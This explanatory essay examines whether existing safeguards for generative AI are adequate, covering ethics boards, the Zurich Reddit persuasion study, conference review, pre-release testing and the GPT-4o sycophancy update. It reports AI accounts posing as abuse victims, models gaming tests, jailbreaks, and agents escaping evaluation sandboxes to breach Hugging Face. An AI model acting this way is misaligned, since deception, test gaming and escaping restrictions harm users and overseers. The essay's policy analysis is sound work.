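# Are existing safeguards adequate for generative AI, and what have professional bodies and researchers proposed instead?

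## The claim that existing safeguards will not suffice

On 27 June 2023 the Technology Policy Council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computing professionals, published a statement on generative AI. Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound, video, code or actions in response to a request. ChatGPT, OpenAI's conversational system, had been public for about seven months. The council called for great care in researching, building and using such systems, and said that existing "mechanisms and modes for avoiding such harm likely will not suffice." The sentence appears in *GenAI* (2023), a digest by the ACM's special interest group on AI (SIGAI).

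The ACM is a professional body, a membership association that sets standards of conduct or competence for an occupation. It can advise legislators and publish codes for its members, but it has no authority over a company that wants to release a model. Jeanna Matthews, Ravi Jain and Alejandro Saucedo wrote the statement, according to BigDATAwire's *Regs Needed for High-Risk AI, ACM Says* (2023); Jain chaired the council's working group on generative AI. They wrote four of the eight principles for generative AI and took the other four from a statement that ACM (2022) had released shortly before ChatGPT appeared. That earlier statement covered algorithms that governments and companies use to make or recommend decisions with far-reaching effects on people.

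The council doubts that existing safeguards will suffice because AI systems are growing more powerful, change quickly, are widely used, and could do serious or even catastrophic harm. Each reason is plausible, and some have gained support since. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) into a single Capabilities Index, and found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. There are also signs of growing power outside the benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026. That is more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that its maker, Anthropic, had described in April as able to find such flaws on its own. Epoch concluded only that AI "appears" to be behind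 the increase. Disclosure lets the owners repair the flaws, but attackers could use the same skill to find flaws to exploit.

Generative AI is being used in new ways as well as more widely. The ACM's 2023 definition listed text, speech, images, video and code as the content the models produce. Companies now also run the models as agents, software that plans a multi-step task and then browses, edits files and sends messages without a person approving each step. In a 2025 survey of more than 500 technology leaders, 48% were already deploying or adopting such agents, according to Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns*. That figure counts trials as well as full use and comes only from technology leaders, so it probably overstates how widely agents are used across the economy.

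Still, the council asserts that existing safeguards will not suffice without naming the mechanisms that would fail. Its grounds describe the technology, not the performance of any safeguard, and some safeguards can work tolerably well even when a technology is powerful, fast-moving and everywhere. "Suffice" could also mean either that present safeguards need additions or, more strongly, that no amount of repair would make them adequate and other institutions have to replace them. Choosing between these readings requires examining the safeguards one by one.

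### The safeguards already in place

Responsibility for a generative AI system falls on both the developer, which trains the model, and the deployer, which uses it in its own product or work. A hospital is a deployer when it buys a tool that summarises patients' notes. Developers and deployers may both face a review, meaning any procedure that examines a project, model or product and can approve, change or stop it.

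A system meets the existing safeguards in roughly this order:

- While the system is still a research project, an ethics committee may ask whom the work could hurt.
- Before release, the developer tests what the model can do and how it fails, sometimes with outside help.
- The developer's own safety policy lays down which dangerous abilities call for which precautions, up to a halt.
- After release, the developer discloses what it knows about the model, and people report incidents, events in which the system caused harm or came close to causing it.
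- Technical standards, which committees of experts negotiate, set out common ways of doing all of this, and they usually arrive last.

Matthews told BigDATAwire in 2023 that US law did not broadly regulate the use of AI outside sectors that were already heavily regulated, such as health care and finance. She complained that nothing required developers or deployers to manage risk, even in the most dangerous uses.

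### Five questions to put to a review

Whether a safeguard is adequate depends on several things that are easy to confuse. Five questions distinguish them, and each can be illustrated with an everyday example of a safeguard failing.

- Coverage: does the review look at the harm in question? A health inspector who passes a restaurant's kitchen has not looked at the wiring, and the place can burn down with a clean certificate on the wall.
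- Timing: does the result arrive while someone can still act on it? House buyers who receive the surveyor's report a week after signing learn about the damp too late.
- Validity: does the review measure what it claims to measure? A driving test on paper alone would pass people who cannot steer.
- Independence: are the reviewers free of the people they judge? A landlord who chooses and pays the boiler inspector, and can choose another next year, will tend to get a pass.
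- Power to stop: does a bad result have consequences? If a promoter can send a boxer out for the next round against the ringside doctor's advice, the examination protects nobody.

Of the council's grounds, breadth of use mainly raises the question of coverage. Matthews contrasted people who use ChatGPT for a poem, or for smooth wording on a subject they know well, with people who rely on it for facts they cannot check. Both groups use the same model, but a reviewer who has examined only the harmless use has learned little about the risky one. Catastrophic harm makes timing and the power to stop more urgent. Incident reports, lawsuits and recalls all rely on learning from a failure, which is reasonable only if the failure is small enough to recover from.

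Valid testing gets harder as AI systems become more powerful, because a test that caught last year's failures may miss this year's. Software for detecting AI-written text is a modest example. Schools and employers were eager for it in 2023, but ACM SIGAI warned that no detector was reliable enough to be the sole basis for a life-altering decision. Epoch AI has since tested three commercial detectors. All three caught nearly every passage that came from a simple prompt, but missed roughly one in five that imitated a particular author's style. A school that tested its detector only on passages from simple prompts would overestimate its protection, since pupils who want to escape detection have good reason to imitate an author's style.

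None of the four grounds concerns independence. Developers evaluating their own products would be a problem even with a slow and narrow technology, so any claim that existing safeguards lack independence needs separate evidence.

### How long a result stays valid

Timing is the one question of the five that reduces to simple arithmetic. Suppose a review takes T weeks, and the thing under review changes materially after L weeks, counting both from the day the version first appears. The result exists only from week T to week L. It therefore holds for at most

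(L − T) / L

of the version's life, and for none of it when T exceeds L.

The supplier of the hospital's note-summarising tool replaces the underlying model every 16 weeks, and the hospital's review takes 12. Each finished review therefore covers the supplier's current model for only four of every 16 weeks. During the other 12, the hospital can use a version it hasn't finished checking, or it can wit until the review ends. Waiting avoids the risk of using an unchecked model, but doctors then get each version for only four weeks before the next one arrives. If the supplier replaced the model every ten weeks, each version would be replaced before its review ended.

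The fraction is an upper limit, because staff may start using the tool for something the reviewers never considered, and the result then lapses early even though the model hasn't changed. But reviewers need not start from scratch each time. If the hospital could review only what had changed and finish in four weeks, the fraction would rise from a quarter to three quarters. Much also depends on what "materially" means and who decides whether a change meets that standard.

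One measure of how fast the systems under review change is the turnover at the top of Epoch AI's index. GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 leading models up to June 2026, which had a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led for the longest of the 17, at 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* describes the lead as having "changed hands 17 times", but Epoch counts models, not companies, so the total includes changes such as o1 replacing o1-mini, another OpenAI model.

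Any rise in the score, however small, also counts as a change of leader. In the table behind Epoch's turnover figures, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.29 and Claude Fable 5, a later release, scores 161.00, with margins of error that overlap almost entirely. In Epoch AI's table of record scores, Claude Fable 5 leads by 162.48 to 161.71. So whether the lead changed in June 2026 depends on the edition of the index. Epoch acknowledged that several leads would lengthen moderately if it counted only statistically significant changes.

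More important for reviewers, a model remains in use after it loses the lead. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reported that Anthropic, when it launched Claude Fable 5.2, still recommended the older Claude Opus 5.5 for everyday coding and office work. An older model can also help protect a newer one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more* reported that filters in Claude Fable 5 pass requests that touch on topics such as cybersecurity or biology to Claude Opus 4.8. A sound review of Opus 4.8 was therefore at least as useful after Fable 5 began relying on it.

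Seven weeks is the right value of L for a claim about the best that AI can do, but badly wrong for a claim about a particular product in a particular hospital. If an agency spends 12 weeks establishing that no available model can carry out a certain kind of attack, and a stronger model typically appears every seven weeks, the finding may be out of date on the day it is published. During the year when GPT-4 was the strongest model, a finding that took 12 weeks would have held for about three quarters of the year. The claim about the hospital product lapses when the product or its use changes, and the turnover figures don't predict when that will happen.

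### The case for adapting what exists

Many people would accept the council's four grounds but still reject the stronger reading of its conclusion. Existing law, product testing and company practice were not designed for generative AI, but they can change, and some of them have. In February 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley argued that frameworks made for static models do not fit agents that set sub-goals and delegate work to other agents. In response, PPC Land reported, they published an extension of the existing risk management framework from the US standards institute NIST. The ACM had done much the same when it carried over four principles from 2022.

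The authorities are not always slow, either. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi described how the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its release, when officials learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. The government evidently had the power to stop a model, though it used that power only after the public had access. The episode is weaker evidence on validity. Thezvi considered it obvious that determined experts can jailbreak any model, and if so, one more jailbreak is little evidence of whether this model was more dangerous than those left on sale.

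The pace of change may be less of an obstacle than the turnover figures suggest. The Decoder read the same figures as a sign of fiercer competition, with smaller but more frequent jumps in capability. If most new leading models are only small improvements, much of what a reviewer learned about one model will apply to the next, and a short supplementary check may be enough.

New institutions such as a licensing office or a corps of auditors need people who can judge advanced models, and developers want to hire the same people. Fixed costs burden small firms most, and a rule broad enough to cover dangerous uses will also slow many harmless ones. Matthews shared this last concern and wanted to limit mandatory risk management to the systems with the most severe and most probable consequences. The ACM did not join the groups then calling for a pause in AI research. Her remarks fit the weaker reading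 of the statement, that existing safeguards need additions.

Others within the ACM have since gone further. Its Europe Technology Policy Committee wants to "fundamentally rethink" how governments approach agents, according to ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe*. A later brief from the Technology Policy Council examined the White House's National Policy Framework for AI and the guidance on agents that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five allied agencies issued on 1 May 2026. Compare the Cloud reported that the council found neither fully settles who is accountable for what an agent does.

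The disagreement is largely about why a given safeguard falls short. If it is too slow or too narrow, more staff, a wider remit or a quicker partial check may fix it, and the case for a new institution is weak. A review is much harder to fix when the organization being reviewed pays for it, chooses the reviewers and can ignore the result, because better tests would change none of that.

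## Ethics review of AI research

Ethics review is the earliest of the existing safeguards, and it can take place while a project is still easy to change. In the United States, institutional review boards (IRBs) conduct this review. Universities and hospitals set up these committees to protect research participants. Their guiding principles come from the Belmont Report of 1979, a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Federal agencies turned those principles into a regulation called the Common Rule.

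### What a review board can decide

A review board must assess research that has human subjects. Under the Common Rule, a human subject is a living person whose identifiable private information a researcher uses, or about whom the researcher gathers data through interaction. The researcher sends the board a protocol setting out what participants will do and see. According to Penn IRB's *Criteria for IRB Approval of Research* (2023), the board must find that the design keeps risks to participants low and that the remaining risks are reasonable, given any benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge the study should yield.

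Researchers cannot start collecting data until the board approves the protocol, and they have to go back to it if the design changes. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) point out in *ESR* that outright rejection is rare; more often the board returns a protocol with comments. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) also has a section on suspending or ending an approval. A board therefore has real power to stop the studies it reviews, but most work on generative AI never comes before one.

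### Why most generative AI work never reaches a board

If a laboratory trains a language model on a billion public web pages, the project is usually considered to have no human subjects, even though people wrote every page. This is because the laboratory interacts with nobody and a public post is not private information. Review boards at Stanford University, where Bernstein and colleagues work, treat research about an algorithm as outside their remit.

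Members of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it, which makes the forum's archive attractive to researchers who study persuasion. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) ran language models on that archive and stated that it needed no review board approval because it had recruited no participants. Many other studies also seem to go without board approval. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 finding that only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned a review board or anything similar, though some of the rest may have had a review without reporting it.

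Funding creates a second gap, because the Common Rule applies to research that federal agencies conduct or support. A company that trains a model with its own money is mostly free of it. Some companies review their research voluntarily. Microsoft Research has had an ethics review programme since 2013 that considers effects on communities as well as individuals, but Bernstein and colleagues regard such a broad view as rare.

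Even when a study does reach a board, the board examines only some of its risks. Under section 46.111 of the rule, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as risks within its responsibility. A board reviewing an experiment on AI persuasion would therefore consider whether a participant might become distressed, but not whether a political campaign might later use the same technique on millions of voters. There is a reasonable case for this limit, since review boards have no special skill in forecasting, and a board free to weigh effects on public policy could block research whose likely findings it disliked. But the limit also excludes most of the catastrophic harm that worried the ACM's council, and hiring more staff or meeting more often would not allow boards to consider it.

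### The Zurich experiment

An ethics committee did examine another study on ChangeMyView. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team posted AI-written comments there to measure how well language models change people's minds. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments and described how the team produced them. Language models drafted sixteen replies to a post, another model picked the best in a knockout contest, and the winning reply appeared after a random delay. For some replies, a model first inferred the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from old posts. The instructions for that step, printed in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

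The AI accounts claimed a personal identity or experience in 42.9% of the comments. Some of these claims were minor, such as working in tech, but others were much more serious. *META*, a post by the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The committee had seen a less specific proposal. The university told the Washington Post that its Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had reviewed a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation, with four studies, one of which would put chatbots into online forums (Ho, 2025). The researchers told the moderators that the rules allowed a group application before the details of each study were settled. The moderators said that the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and that the team switched to personalised ones without consulting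 it again.

A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" before it began and had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The team admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, and it did not tell participants about the experiment while it was running.

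The researchers could ignore the advice because it was not binding. According to the University of Zurich's *UZH Policy on the Ethical Review of Research Projects Involving Human Subjects* (2018), Swiss law requires approval for research on disease or on the structure and functioning of the body, but generally not for studies of mental processes in healthy people. The university offers its own review of those studies, mainly because funders and publishers ask for one. The policy lists deceiving participants and observing people who do not know they are in an experiment as designs that can do harm. So the university had recognised this kind of danger years earlier but still left the decision to the researchers. It later said that the lead researcher had left in September, before the experiment began, and that nobody then at the university had worked on it.

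The Zurich researchers argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was too important to leave unstudied. They also said they had checked every comment for harm before it was posted. The invented rape victim passed that check, so their idea of harm must have been narrow. AI persuasion can sometimes be studied with participants' consent. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes an experiment that had ethics approval and informed consent, and in which participants learned only afterwards whether a human or an AI had been trying to persuade them. That experiment used a quiz, though, and people who have signed up for a quiz may react differently from people arguing on a forum they use every week. The Zurich team therefore had a scientific reason for wanting a natural setting, but a much weaker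 reason for not asking the moderators, who said they would have refused.

The team contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment ended, and the moderators told the forum's members on 26 April. The principal investigator received a formal warning. The committee had no legal authority to prevent publication, and the university at first defended publishing, saying that the risks were minimal and the insights important. Then Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. The university says they chose this voluntarily, but the order of events suggests that public anger and Reddit's lawyers had more influence than the ethics review.

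The committee now intends to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before an experiment starts. The moderators had asked for a stronger requirement, that researchers get explicit permission from a forum's moderators. An American board with authority over the study could have withheld approval and insisted on reviewing the switch to personalised arguments, but it may not have foreseen the worst comments. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, told the Swiss research magazine Horizons that she would have checked the level of risk, the need for deception, the value of the knowledge and the plan for informing people afterwards. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), she also said that she would have required the moderators' authorisation, but conceded that she might not have predicted an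 AI posing as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim.

Her remark points to a validity problem particular to generative AI. In an ordinary persuasion study, the committee can read the messages that participants will receive. Here a model composed each message after approval, in response to a post that had not been written when the committee decided. A committee could ask for a few hundred trial outputs before it decides, or read a sample during the first week. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argued for adding a review after the event, because some researchers had come to treat advance approval as a box-ticking hurdle. Such a review would come too late for the people in the first study, but a committee could learn from it what to ask about the next one.

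### Review by conferences

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, and acceptance at a leading one matters a great deal to a career, so the organisers can influence work that no review board sees. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, began requiring authors to write a statement on the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. A year later it replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist and introduced ethics guidelines, and specialist ethics reviewers examined papers that ordinary reviewers had flagged. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2021 round produced several conditional acceptances and one rejection on ethical grounds. It also summarises earlier research, including two studies of the 2020 statements, as showing that authors varied in how they discussed harms and that principles were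 hard to put into practice. A checklist makes answers easier to compare, but it shows reviewers less of an author's reasoning than even a poor written statement.

Nishi and colleagues then tested whether an ethics flag changes the research itself. They used ICLR, another leading conference, because it publishes reviews even of rejected papers. Among 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026, they found 2,498 with an ethics flag, of which 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. They searched for later versions of those papers, checked the likely matches by hand and identified 446 resubmissions. They then compared the part of each paper that had drawn the objection before and after resubmission.

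| What changed after the flag | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly the wording, such as limitations or claims | 153 | 34.3% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17.0% |

Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them once the paper was rejected. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, so the next conference's reviewers might easily miss it. One author the team interviewed said peer review was "mostly to filter out papers."

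The 83% without a substantive change does not show how many flags were useless. The team traced resubmissions for only about a quarter of the rejected and withdrawn papers, and some authors may have abandoned a project because of the flag. The comparison excluded accepted papers, on which a conference can impose conditions. Some flags were presumably mistaken, and authors could reasonably ignore those. On the other hand, some of the 76 may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons. Only three of the 25 authors invited to an interview took part, so the study is better evidence of what authors did than of why.

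Nishi and colleagues want authors to confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper, so that an independent ethics reviewer can look at the concern again. This would take little effort and would stop the concern from being lost when a paper is rejected. Their other main proposal is to require an early ethics submission, before data collection, as a condition for submitting the full paper later. This addresses a deeper problem, which is that conference review happens late. By the time reviewers read a paper, the authors have usually gathered the data, built the system and run most of the experiments. Reviewers can still improve the account of the risks, but if they ask for different data, the authors may have to start a different project.

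Neither reform would affect a developer that doesn't need to publish at a conference. Many frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the best performance available, don't have to pass peer review before release, and their developers describe them in their own reports. Even if a conference rejected a paper on such a model, the developer could keep selling the model.

### Making money wait for the review

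Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) moves the examination to the start of a project and attaches it to something researchers want. Bernstein and colleagues built it with an AI institute at the university that awards research grants. It works as follows:

1. Applicants submit a statement with their grant proposal. They describe risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, then set out principles for reducing those risks and the design decisions that follow.
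2. The institute judges scientific merit as usual and forwards the proposals it would like to fund.
3. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases.
4. Applicants with serious issues to resolve reply and revise, sometimes in several rounds.
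5. The panel sends the institute a recommendation. The institute releases the money only once the process is complete, but it keeps the final decision.

The second half of the statement corrected a flaw in the first design, which was that applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. Requiring a response to the risk made that harder. An outside panel also helps because researchers are generally poor at spotting ethical issues in their own work, as *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* notes. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) observes that funders who ask about impact mostly use the language of public benefit, which gives applicants little incentive to mention harm.

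In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small seed grants. The panel asked for a further response on all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals, and eventually supported every one. The commitments it obtained varied. After the panel asked whether an AI tutoring system would be used to replace teachers, the team building it committed to designing it for a classroom with a teacher present. A team working on workplace stress sensors promised to explain the privacy protections in its papers. Those explanations might influence other researchers, but they would not bind an employer who later bought the technology.

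Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants, and 23 replied. Of those who answered, 58% felt that the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. These results are encouraging, but they come from a small group judging its own behaviour. The survey did not measure attitudes beforehand, some researchers had applied because they liked the idea of the review, and the people reporting the results had designed the process. Still, few proposals in this field have even this much evidence. In *Ethical Concerns of Generative AI and Mitigation Strategies*, Huang, Arora and colleagues (2025) examined 39 papers and found that only 13 included any empirical evaluation.

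Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could use the same arrangement by making new staff positions depend on the review. For a large model, computing time would be the more obvious thing to withhold, since training cannot start without it. The funder does not have to be an outside body. Stanford's institute belonged to the same university as its applicants, but it could turn down any one project without much loss. Executives who allocate a developer's computing time have more to lose by refusing a project, because they also answer for the company's revenue, and investors share their interest in a release. An internal safety board that reports to those executives could delay a project only for as long as they let it.

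A company could let people with no stake in the product decide, but they would need access to confidential plans, and the company would have to accept a refusal. Stanford's experience provides little guidance on how a refusal would be received, because its panel never had to recommend against funding and the researchers could meet its requests without giving up their projects. Public agencies could require a similar review of companies that apply for grants or free computing time, but the developers of the largest models have the least need to apply.

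## Testing before release

People who test a model shortly before release can judge the finished system, whereas an ethics committee judges a plan. Testers use evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. The developer runs most of these tests and normally decides what to do about the results, so a bad result can stop a product quickly if the company's managers decide that it should.

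### From a list of harms to a launch decision

Testers first choose the harms to look for. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to define exactly what they want to measure, and what they are leaving out, before they run any tests. The network's members are government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. For the hospital's note-summarising tool, "accuracy" is too vague, but a tester can count how often a summary omits an allergy that the notes record. Developers of frontier models also test for a few abilities that could cause catastrophic harm, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, which their safety policies link to capability thresholds.

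The next step is capability evaluation, in which evaluators give the model a set of tasks and a program or another language model grades the answers. A capable model may do badly on a poorly worded question, so evaluators adjust the wording, the settings and the amount of reasoning to find out what the model can do. This is called elicitation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using about 70–80% of the tasks to make these adjustments and reporting the score on the remaining tasks, which nobody should look at until the adjustments are finished. Otherwise, evaluators may find wording that happens to suit those particular questions and overestimate the model's abilities. The developer's staff run these evaluations, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run their own tests on some models.

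Red teams are less systematic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company uses both employees and outsiders, and reserves red teaming for frontier models and products with risky new features. A red team can show that a failure is possible, but if it finds nothing, the developer knows only that these people did not find a way to make the model fail in the time they had. The developer can't calculate a failure rate from either result, because red teamers choose the attempts they think most likely to work.

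Safeguards need separate tests because a model can behave very differently without the instructions, filters and monitoring programs that its developer puts around it. Before the public release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it in simulated hacking exercises with OpenAI's standard safeguards off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unauthorised attack through software that the targets relied on, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in a different hacking test, the tendency to break into surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Testing without safeguards therefore exaggerates the danger from ordinary customers, but it better indicates what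 could happen if someone got past the safeguards or if the company used the model internally without them.

Finally, people at the company weigh the results and decide whether to release the model. France's evaluation institute advises evaluators to decide at the start which results would change the next step, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Without such a rule, managers who want to launch can treat almost any result as acceptable. In spring 2025, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI launch mostly concerned malicious users. The company also tested for deception and hallucination (inventing facts), but used those results mainly to track progress.

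In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how long any of these stages took, but its release schedule sets a rough limit. The company issued five major updates to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model, in about a year. If it prepared them one after another, it had about ten weeks on average to both train and test each one. Some individual tests take a sizable part of that time. OpenAI was running a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym on July 8, 2026, and still had runs active on July 19.

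Understanding a strange result can take longer still. METR, which evaluates AI models, thinks a full independent investigation of an agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A developer that notices something odd in the last week of a ten-week cycle must either delay the release or launch without knowing the cause.

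### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester draws n requests at random from real use and the model handles every one safely. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

With any higher failure rate, more than 95% of such tests would have produced at least one failure. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

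A model that completes 10,000 trials without failing could still fail 3 times in every 10,000 requests. If 1.2 billion users each made one request a week, that rate would mean 360,000 failures a week.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a week in 1.2 billion requests, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,600,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 360,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,600 |
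| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 12 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but the test cannot establish that. Whether this uncertainty matters depends on the harm. A company can tolerate its product writing 360,000 clumsy poems a week, but not encouraging 360,000 users in despair to hurt themselves. To lower the bound to one in 100 million, it would need 300 million trials without a failure. Checking the answers at one a minute would take people five million hours, or about 2,500 working years.

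Companies therefore use automatic graders, which miss some failures. If a grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n, so finding no failures in 10,000 trials is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 6 in 10,000.

All of this assumes that the test requests are a random sample of real use, and they rarely are. Testers write many of them before they know who will use the product and for what. Suppose one real conversation in 1,000 involves a person in a mental health crisis and the test set contains no such conversation. The model could fail every person in crisis and still pass every test. Attackers make the sample even less representative, because they search for rare requests that work and then repeat or share them.

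Agents with tools are harder to test because they can do harm through their actions on other systems, and a simulated inbox or website reproduces only some of what those systems do. Long tasks also give an agent many chances to go wrong. If each step carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of failure, the agent will fail in about 5% of 500-step tasks. That figure assumes the steps are independent, but an early mistake can alter everything that follows. Long tasks are also slow and expensive to run. A tester who can afford only 200 of them, and sees no failure, can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1.5%.

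Statisticians can extrapolate from a feasible number of tests to rare behaviour. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, so a tester can work out how likely it is to give a particular harmful answer, even one that would appear only once in millions of attempts. The tester does this for many prompts and notes the highest probability. For example, the highest might be 1 in a billion among 100 prompts, 1 in 10 million among 1,000, and 1 in 100,000 among 10,000. Each tenfold increase in prompts raises the highest probability a hundredfold. If the pattern holds, the worst of 100,000 prompts will produce the harmful answer once in every 1,000 attempts, which warns the developer before anyone has seen the answer.

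The pattern may not hold, though, especially if customers' prompts differ in kind from those in the sample. The tester also has to know which answer to look for. That is feasible for a known recipe, but much harder for an agent that can cause the same damage through thousands of sequences of actions.

### Faulty and outgrown tests

More trials do not help if the test measures the wrong thing. Some tests contain faulty items, such as questions with a wrong answer key or tasks that nobody can complete. In a test of dangerous abilities, these can make a model look safer than it is. For example, a company might require stronger safeguards once a model solves 80 of 100 hacking tasks. If 25 of the tasks are broken, no model can score above 75, and the safeguards will never take effect.

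ExploitGym may have had a fault of this kind. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before July 2026. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the experts who built the test suspected a few tasks might be impossible. If all 198 were impossible, a model that solved every other task would score 78%, and an evaluator who didn't know they were impossible would conclude that the model could still improve a good deal.

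Other faults make a model look more able than it is. The test questions may have been in its training data, or it may find a loophole, such as looking up the answers online or deleting a check that its program would have failed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to read the transcripts as well as the scores, because average scores often don't reveal such problems.

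A sound test can also become saturated, meaning that the leading models all score too highly for it to distinguish between them. A saturated test can still show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that the ability remains limited, which is what developers usually want to claim before a release. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, a possibility that AISI acknowledged for its Astra results.

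Automatic grading affects what evaluators choose to measure. A program can easily check whether a model found the password hidden in a hacking exercise, but it is much harder to grade whether a reply encourages a user's worst impulses. Evaluators may therefore measure something easier instead, such as whether users liked the reply.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had that problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

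The update had passed its automated evaluations and done well in an A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new version and the company compared their ratings and behaviour with other users'. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were mainly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The release process had no specific test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company gave the evaluation and A/B results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

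The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a return to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the testers. OpenAI largely agreed. But a company that cancelled a launch every time an employee felt uneasy about the tone would release very little, and these testers had not identified the fault. Their doubts were a reason to run another test. The failure was common enough that OpenAI could have found it by giving the old and new versions a few hundred prompts in which a user proposes something foolish and counting how often each version agreed.

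A larger A/B test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion, since people tend to like being agreed with. The update had also trained the model partly to earn approval, using a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI then considered those ratings again when it judged the A/B test, treating approval as evidence that the training had gone well.

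Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when users' ratings were good.

### When the test does the harm

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible. It was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and use security flaws, and had turned off many of its normal safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

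They got around both restrictions. Between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also entered a system belonging to a customer of another cloud company and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI says that none of its customers' data was affected.

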